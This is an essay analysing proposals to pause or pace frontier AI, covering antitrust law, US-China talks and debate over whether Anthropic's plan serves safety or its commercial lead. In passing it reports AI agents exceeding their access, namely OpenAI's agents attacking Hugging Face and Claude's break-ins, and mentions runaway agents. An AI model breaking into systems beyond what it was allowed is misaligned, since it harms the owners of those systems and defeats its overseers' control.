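| Version | Antitrust risk | What makes a company comply |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Little | Public pressure |
| Companies agree with one another | High, possibly illegal per se | The agreement and any penalties in it |
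| Each company has a contract with a shared auditor | Lower, but still uncertain | The contract and the auditor's reports |
| The law requires a pause | Largely disappears | Government penalties |

A shared auditor helps because no company has to make a promise to a competitor. Each signs its own contract with the auditor, which runs the tests and announces the pauses. But if one company's failed test obliges the others to stop, a court could still find an agreement between competitors. Courts have long found conspiracies among rivals who coordinated through a go-between. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple had organised a conspiracy among book publishers.

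The contracts would be safer if each company's duty to pause depended only on tests of its own models. The auditor could publish whether each company was keeping its commitments, and the others could decide how to respond. In an assurance game this might be enough, because a company only needs to know that its rivals have paused. In a prisoner's dilemma someone also has to punish cheats, and competitors who agreed to fine one another for releasing a product too early would look much like a cartel.

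A law can impose the penalty without that danger, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. It also binds companies that would never have signed a contract. This is a strong reason to put Amodei's waiting period or a capability threshold into law, even if every leading company says it would comply voluntarily. The government could also make racing less attractive without requiring a pause. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggested to Huamani and Chan that governments make companies more responsible for the risks their models pose, or limit data centres' access to electricity and water.

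### Proposals for an international pause

US law cannot bind a developer in China, and the Anthropic Institute's June essay treated any credible pause as an international project. It argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Quartz (2026) reports that Jack Clark, who wrote the essay with Marina Favaro, compared AI development to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. In a passage reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute promised to research and help build the systems a pause would require.

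It also warned that without a global mechanism, companies and governments would have to make safety decisions under competitive and geopolitical pressure. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) quotes this warning but disputes the premise. The project's published research challenges the claim that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. If that research is right, an international pause would have much less to prevent.

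Mills reports that on 21 September OpenAI also called for international technical standards for frontier AI, under US leadership. Common standards would make a pause easier to define, but other governments may not want the US to lead.

Amodei's September essay ranked four possible agreements with China and other authoritarian governments from easiest to hardest:

1. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
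2. Tests of models before release, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. A speed limit on AI that improves itself.
4. Full pacing or a pause, with a substantial limit on the overall rate of development.

The order makes sense in terms of the game, because a government gains little by breaking a ban on helping terrorists make pathogens, but a great deal by secretly speeding up its AI research while its rival waits. The last two agreements therefore need much better verification. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles, and argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. But satellites could count missile silos, whereas hardware checks on AI training are still being developed, and inspectors can't use them to find out why someone used a model.

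Musk has proposed that American companies and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" test one another's models, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Competitors have good reason to look hard for faults, but also to exaggerate them if a bad result would delay a rival. Few companies would hand an unreleased model to a competitor. A neutral tester would avoid both problems.

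### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have started to talk about AI, but not about a pause. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed the channel. It could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't let either country check what the other is training.

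Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". According to Voice of America, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

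These commitments are closest to the first of Amodei's four agreements. Wachter called the cooperation needed for a real slowdown "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. The November talks so far give little reason to disagree, although even a hotline creates contacts that negotiators could use later.

### Whether a pause would help China

The most common objection to an American pause is that Chinese developers would keep working and catch up. Amodei's two main answers are that the United States has other ways to slow China down, particularly controls on the export of advanced chips, and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz accepts both. Amodei also supports three bills that would tighten those controls: the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.

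The design of a pause determines how much of the lead it would use up. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and Chinese developers don't slow down at all. On the earlier estimate, a 75-day waiting period would slow American progress to about 87% of its normal rate. American developers would lose roughly 1.6 months of progress a year, so their lead would last almost four years. If each new model made researchers twice as productive as the one before, progress would fall to 76% of its normal rate and the lead would last about two years. A complete halt would use it up in six months. The objection is therefore strong against a long American moratorium but fairly weak against the measures Amodei proposes.

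The simple calculation also leaves out some ways caution could protect the lead. Developers can train a model on the answers of a rival's public model, so a pause on release would deprive Chinese companies of material to copy. Theft of a frontier model's weights could quickly wipe out the lead, so the security work during Anthropic's training delay helps protect that lead.

However, export controls may make an agreement harder to reach. They reduce what China can gain by racing, but Chinese officials may see little point in agreeing to a joint slowdown with a government that is trying to hold their companies back. The two sides would also want different kinds of pause. A pause that began at a fixed level of capability would let Chinese developers continue until they caught up with the Americans, which would suit China and alarm Washington. If both countries waited for the same period after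 each new model, the United States would probably keep its lead, and China would have less reason to agree.

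## Safety measure or competitive strategy

Requiring an equal wait after each new model would help the United States stay ahead of China, but it would also tend to keep the leading American company ahead of its rivals. Anthropic is one of the leaders, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the best-known plan for such a rule. Critics on the right and the left therefore suspect that the plan serves Anthropic. Others accept that Amodei means well but think he asks for far too little.

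### The case for taking it at face value

In his November essay, Amodei argues that AI's dangers depend largely on how developers build it and how societies govern it. Careful developers can make the risks very small, but competition puts them at a disadvantage. If a rule binds every frontier company and outsiders check that each one obeys, a company can slow down without losing customers to rivals. Until such a rule exists, he thinks a leading company can raise standards by example. Rivals can copy the safety methods it publishes, and its detailed accounts of risk help the public oversee the whole industry. He writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

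Anthropic's word is not the only evidence of the danger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI's and Meta's chief scientists signed the July statement on automated research, although neither company gains when Anthropic does. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), Semafor technology journalist Reed Albergotti examined the charge that Anthropic's warnings are a commercial tactic and judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking" their concern. That is one journalist's impression, but some of Anthropic's sharper critics share it.

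### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump and was the White House's AI czar until March 2026, has made the opposite case for more than a year. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. In March he said that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release models or sell AI chips. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, reports that he also allowed that Anthropic might be motivated by ideology rather than money.

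*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes an exchange with Amodei in August in which Sacks put the argument most fully. He argued that a company frightens the public, the government sets up an agency to approve models, and only the biggest developers can afford to satisfy it. Start-ups and open models, whose weights anyone can download, then drop out. He also said that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". Sacks called the agency "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long queues for testing and a disadvantage against China, which he said would not adopt the same constraints.

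That last point is his best because it is also an argument about safety. If only two or three companies may build the strongest models, a mistake or an abuse of power at one of them affects everyone. Amodei concedes that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running strong models takes a lot of computing, but he denies that only one or a few companies will survive.

The length of the queue depends on how many models the rule covers. Suppose five companies each submit six models a year and each test takes 60 days. The tester needs about five teams working all year (30 × 60 / 365 ≈ 4.9), and eight would leave some slack. If the rule covered 50 developers with four models each, the tester would need 33 teams to keep up, and a backlog would soon form if the agency was short of staff. Sacks's warning is therefore much stronger against a broad licensing scheme than against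 one that covers a handful of companies.

In September, after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he said the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He rejected both an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and any approval process that would replace product liability. But his advice is hard to follow because antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to build less, and customers sued the companies over an alleged agreement of that kind five days after Constantin's report.

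Sacks has interests of his own. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether he was hypocritical to accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture when he and others on the White House AI team come from wealthy Silicon Valley circles. It also asked whether Anthropic was hypocritical to profess fear of AI while raising and spending billions to advance it. Answering these questions would not establish whether an approval agency is a good idea.

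Kahn responds to Sacks by pointing to San Francisco's more than 3,000 restaurants, which compete fiercely under food safety and labour rules even though big chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist where a newcomer needs only a kitchen, but it is less reassuring about AI development, where a newcomer needs tens of thousands of chips and faces perhaps five established rivals.

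### Critics who accept that Amodei is sincere

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, believes Amodei is sincere but doesn't want him in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf likes the three ideas in Amodei's September essay in outline: outside evaluators, common rules for AI companies in democracies, and coordination with China. But he thinks the details all benefit Anthropic, and he expects the company to revise them whenever they get in its way. The journalist Timothy Noah made a similar argument that week. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to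 Anthropic and OpenAI.

Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators. Like Gyges, he objects that they lack the legal authority of bank supervisors, and he also asks who pays them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He expects that an evaluator earning a fifth of that would soon apply to join the company. But if evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will come from people with a stake in Anthropic's success. He compares the arrangement to Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

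The argument about authority is convincing, but the one about pay is too simple, because pooled fees could fund decent salaries. Karpf also writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. That was a fair worry about the September essay, in which industry and governments would set the pace together, but it doesn't describe the November plan, in which a government agency could block a model and Congress would make the evaluators compulsory. Karpf predicts that Anthropic will revise its proposals when they hurt the company, and we can check that against what Anthropic does.

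The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's proposed law, but he calls the standard that Anthropic is leading others towards "woefully inadequate". As Mowshowitz reads him, Amodei has to believe that good engineering and moderate caution can make AI safe, because otherwise nothing would justify staying at the frontier. If controlling a superintelligence is much harder than that, racing with better safeguards than one's rivals still ends in disaster and makes those rivals move faster. Mowshowitz adds that by Amodei's own account, a company in second place or tied for first can also set an example.

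Proof of Amodei's good faith would not answer Mowshowitz's objection, because an honest company could still adopt a rule that is too weak. The forecasts count in Mowshowitz's favour, since even in models from supporters of the waiting period, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months. How much the short delay matters depends on how hard the technical problem is, and the field has no consensus on that.

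### What smaller and open developers say

Developers of open models alleged regulatory capture long before Sacks did. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Amodei, Altman and Hassabis of attempting it, and warned that "a small number of companies will control AI" if they succeeded. Meta, itself a large company, was giving away the weights of its Llama models at the time.

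The following year, smaller firms objected to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, organised a letter from more than a hundred founders, who argued that the shutdown duty could effectively ban open models because a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Legislators narrowed the duty to copies the developer controls, but the governor vetoed the bill.

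California's present law and New York's exempt smaller companies from most of their duties. Amodei points to the laws' threshold of $500 million in annual revenue as protection for small developers, but start-ups dispute this, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security. They have some reason to, since a company that is exempt today may be covered later if it grows or legislators lower the threshold. A training run at the lower compute threshold Anthropic wants, 10^25 operations, takes about 6.9 million hours on an H100 chip. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, it would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups could afford. A run of 10^26 operations would cost ten times as much. The lower threshold makes sense if dangerous models are getting cheaper to train, but without a separate revenue test it would cover many small companies.

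A revenue exemption would not solve the problem that a classifier requirement would create for open models. Anthropic is holding back releases until its misuse classifiers improve, and it can do that because customers reach its models through its own servers, where the classifiers run. Someone who downloads an open model can leave the classifiers out. If a law required good classifiers for release above some level of capability, developers of open models could not comply. Amodei told Sacks's side in August that he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. So far that is a wish, and it is hard to see what the rule would look like for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

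### Why economists would expect mixed motives

Economists have three explanations for a company asking the government to regulate it. George Stigler gave the bluntest in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971): "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". An industry's few companies each have a lot at stake, so they organise and lobby, while each member of the much larger public loses too little to bother. Apart from money, companies most want the state to control who may enter their market. In one test, Stigler looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mostly carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete. This is what one would expect if the limits reflected the strength of the interests on each side as well as the state of the roads.

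Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money. Suppose a rule adds $2 to a leading company's cost per unit and $10 to its smaller rivals' cost. If the rivals' higher costs let the market price rise by $5, the leader makes $3 more on each unit. It gains as long as it doesn't lose too many sales, even if every rival stays in business.

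Audits can favor large companies because much of their cost is fixed. An audit that costs $5 million a year takes 0.01% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, 1% at one with $500 million and 10% at one with $50 million. A waiting period, by contrast, delays a company's release, and the leading company usually has the most to lose from a delay.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gives the best-known illustration of how moral and commercial motives can lead people to support the same law. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported it because they sold more when the shops were shut. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, so the bootleggers gained from it without having to argue for it in public. In the AI debate, people who fear a catastrophe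 and shareholders who would like less competition may also want the same law, and some people have both motives, such as an Anthropic employee who is frightened of superintelligence and owns a lot of Anthropic stock.

These theories explain why rules requested by those they would bind deserve scrutiny, but they can't show that such rules are bad. Stigler's railways might have been right that heavy trucks damaged the roads.

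### A rule can be useful and self-serving

DuPont was the largest maker of CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. After years of resisting regulation, it supported international limits in 1986. It was ahead of many competitors in developing substitutes, which sold for more than CFCs. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol the next year and later tightened it into a phase-out. Historians still argue about how much DuPont acted on the science or the business case. Meanwhile, the ozone layer is recovering, and UN scientists expect it to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040.

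A simple condition separates the merit of a rule from the motive behind it. Let a rule lower the yearly chance of a disaster by p, let the disaster do harm H, and let C be the yearly loss from weaker competition. The rule is worth having if

pH > C.

If the disaster would cost $1 trillion and the rule lowers its annual chance by 0.1 percentage points, the benefit is $1 billion a year. Whatever the motive for the rule, weaker competition would cancel that benefit if it cost the customers of a $100 billion industry 1% of what they spend.

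The proposer's motive matters when someone has to estimate p. If the company that wants the rule also supplies the evidence of danger, and exaggerates p tenfold, the true benefit in the example is only $100 million and the rule does more harm than good. A proposer's self-interest is therefore a reason to have an independent verifier supply the evidence as well as check compliance. Knowing whether Amodei was sincere or wanted to hurt his rivals would not establish whether the danger is real or whether 60 days is enough.

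### What each reading predicts

Motive is still worth testing because it affects how far to trust Anthropic with the details of a law and with promises that nobody enforces. A fact helps to decide between the two readings only if it is more likely under one than the other. The table shows what to expect from a company that puts safety first and from one that puts its own advantage first.

| Question | Safety first | Advantage first | The record |
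|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost? | Mainly the leaders, including the proposer | Mainly rivals | Frontier companies, perhaps in equal measure |
| Does the proposer go first? | Yes, even at a real cost | Only if it is cheap | Yes, at an uncertain cost |
| Are small firms exempt? | Yes, unless their models are dangerous | No, or only if they can't catch up | Often exempt; open models unclear |
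| Liability | Stays in full | Compliance becomes a shield | Amodei wants it to stay, but based on fault |
| State law | Federal rules set a minimum | Weak federal rules replace it | A minimum in public; an override in the October draft |

#### Who bears the cost

Amodei says Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. Jack Clark had answered Sacks in the same way in 2025, when, according to The Decoder, he said that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem". The November plan fits that description because it puts its duties on companies at or near the frontier. It would therefore do little to keep start-ups out, which is the best answer to Sacks's original charge.

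It doesn't answer his later one, because a cartel has no need to exclude firms that can't compete with it. It needs the big firms to slow down together, so that each can sell a model for longer before replacing it. Under the earlier assumptions, a 75-day wait would stretch a 120-day cycle to about 137 days, giving each model 14% more time on sale for the same training cost.

Whether the rule protects the leader depends on which models trigger the wait. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and a wait slows a company to 87% of its normal rate. If every company has to wait after improving on its own last model, the rival needs about 3.4 months instead of three to reach the leader's present level, so the lead lasts slightly longer. If only a model better than everybody else's triggers the wait, the leader alone slows and loses its lead in about 23 months. Amodei's phrase for the law, "significantly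 greater capabilities", could mean either trigger. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted covers models that advance the frontier, which is closer to the trigger that hurts the leader.

#### Whether Anthropic binds itself first

Anthropic invited evaluators in, delayed training, held back general releases and adopted the research wait before any law required it. A company that cared only about competitive advantage would more likely have waited for the law. But these steps are good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would have found them too damaging to take, and investors do not seem to have expected much harm from the delay, since the shares rose on the news.

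Anthropic's longer record is mixed. In October Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, listed nine ways he thought Anthropic's conduct contradicted its message, and Amodei replied with a list of his own. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Amodei's list includes Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, strict filters against biological misuse, the delay of its Mythos model, its dispute with the Pentagon, its refusal to sell to Chinese companies, and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and the decision to drop the promise to pause unilaterally. It also includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress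 that Claude's break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, an account the company later retracted.

Amodei says the spending is ordinary business that began before he called for pacing. He admits that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the leaked bill better, and defends the weaker promises as necessary flexibility. Mowshowitz accepts that the items on Amodei's list cost Anthropic a lot, but he thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to act as it did.

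The most important item on Calvin's list for a pause concerns the "frontier compliance framework" that Anthropic has written in addition to its main safety policy. Calvin says the framework is weaker than that policy and contains nothing binding on internal use. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by writing its 14-day wait into the framework, which would make the wait enforceable under California's law.

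#### Liability and state law

Sacks said that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted an approval process that would supersede product liability. If they did, it would be a strong sign of self-interest, because a company could pass a test once and then be protected from lawsuits by people it harmed. Amodei rejects this idea in his November essay, writing in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". He also thinks liability alone is not enough.

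He has a good economic argument for that last point. Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984 that liability deters poorly when the harm could exceed the injurer's assets. Anthropic listed at a value of $1.5 trillion. At $13 million per life, roughly the figure US agencies use, damages for about 115,000 deaths would consume all of it, and the company would have no further financial reason to prevent a larger disaster.

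Amodei also favors a more lenient form of liability than the European Union's. He would hold companies responsible when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", so an injured person would have to prove carelessness. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will apply strict product liability to standalone software, so an injured person will have to prove a defect but not carelessness. Amodei's position is consistent with a sincere belief in mixed remedies, and it would cost Anthropic less than the European rule.

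Anthropic's record looks worst on state law. The company opposed a federal ban on state AI laws in 2025, when Congress was offering nothing in its place. In its June 2026 framework, which accompanied Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it said that Congress should not override state law without a federal law at least as strong, and that any override should be "surgical". Calvin thought some of the language in the confidential October draft was meant to stop states from blocking dangerous models, while the federal government would have faced a very high bar for blocking them. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways, but thought it overrode so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than nothing. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and leave states free to go further "in most areas".

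A company is more likely to show what it wants in a private draft than in a public essay, so the draft deserves more weight than the statements before and after it. Anthropic's promise to rewrite the wording suggests the drafting may have been careless. But carelessness was just as likely to produce an override that was too narrow, and the correction came only after Politico published the text.

This evidence settles little. Suppose a company that put competitive advantage first would be three times as likely to write that override as one that put safety first, but half as likely to delay its own training. Someone who began undecided would end up 60% confident that the company put advantage first. Both ratios are guesses, and modest changes to either would reverse the conclusion.

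### The stock market listing

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, eleven days before it announced the delay. It priced its shares at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and sold 980 million instead of the planned 825 million (Krudy, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, 2026). It raised $81.3 billion, breaking the IPO record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

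The sums involved make a commercial motive plausible. If a favourable law raised Anthropic's value by 1%, shareholders would gain $15 billion. At the $65 billion annual rate reported in August, the company's revenue for six weeks is about $7.5 billion, and a delay in training would cost only a fraction of that because existing models stay on sale. A purely selfish company could therefore have judged a six-week delay a cheap way to win support for the law.

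What Anthropic told investors is also hard to reconcile with its plea for caution. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines the company's S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. By his reading, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic said it would lose to its rivals without it. Amodei's speed limit is meant to slow this same process. The filing also indicated that pacing measures other than embedded evaluators would have to be industry-wide.

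Five weeks later, Anthropic did more on its own than Mowshowitz thought it had promised. This is evidence against the idea that it will never accept a burden unless its rivals do too, though a cynic would reply that Anthropic had already sold the shares.

Karpf's complaint that Amodei didn't delay going public is weaker than it sounds, because a later listing would not by itself have made any model safer. Anthropic could have afforded to wait, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the sale, but it had committed itself to about $800 billion of computing. Being public also forces the company to disclose more. The founders hold a special class of share that should let them largely run the company indefinitely, so new shareholders can't easily push Amodei to hurry, and the founders will have little excuse to blame investors if Anthropic breaks its promises.

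### Facts that fit both readings

Some of each side's favorite evidence does little to show which side is right. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's S-1 warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A frightened company would write that, but so would any company whose lawyers wanted a record that investors had been told. Mowshowitz thought the filing understated the danger.

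Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence protect both its lead and research that could speed up the whole field. Anthropic also supports export controls, which slow Chinese developers who may be less careful but are also its competitors. Dropping its promise to pause even if competitors don't would make sense if it thought pausing alone was useless, but also if it didn't want to fall behind.

The record fits Karpf's description better than Sacks's, though Mowshowitz's criticism holds whichever is right. Anthropic has made some real sacrifices and supported rules that mostly spare small firms, which would be surprising if it were simply pursuing regulatory capture. But it has also loosened its commitments when they threatened its position, and its private draft was weaker than its public stance.

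### Rules that would help the leader less

Whatever Amodei wants, legislators can write the rule to give his company as little advantage as possible, and several of the choices that would do this reduce safety only slightly.

The trigger for a waiting period could depend on the best model any company has trained, so that the leader waits longest and a follower that is only catching up doesn't wait. Companies might then delay to avoid being first, which would slow the race. But a less careful company could catch up with a more careful one, so a separate threshold for dangerous abilities should apply to every company, whatever its rank.

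Audit fees could rise with revenue. At 0.01% of revenue, a company with $500 million would pay only $50,000, and a common fund could cover the rest of its audit. A cheap first test could clear harmless models within days, so only the few that raised concerns would have to wait for further testing. The law could also set deadlines for the testers and fund enough of them to meet those deadlines.

For open models, testers could assess how much danger a release would add beyond that of models people can already download. If it added little, the developer could publish the model without delay. If it added a lot, the developer could first give access to vetted researchers while others worked on defences. The most dangerous models would still stay closed, which would help companies that sell closed models, and no wording of the rule could remove that advantage without also removing the protection.

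Congress could state that passing a test is not a defence in court, and that states may set stricter rules than federal law does. Amodei says he wants both, so Anthropic's lobbyists should have no reason to oppose them. Someone other than the developer should decide which redactions to allow, as an official would under the FRONTIER Act.

The competition authorities could also review the rule's effects every two years or so, checking whether prices had risen, whether any new company had reached the frontier, and how far ahead the leader was. If the rule was entrenching the leaders, they could recommend wider exemptions or lower fees. Giving the whole rule an expiry date instead would be a mistake, because the companies with the best lobbyists could plan their lobbying around that date.
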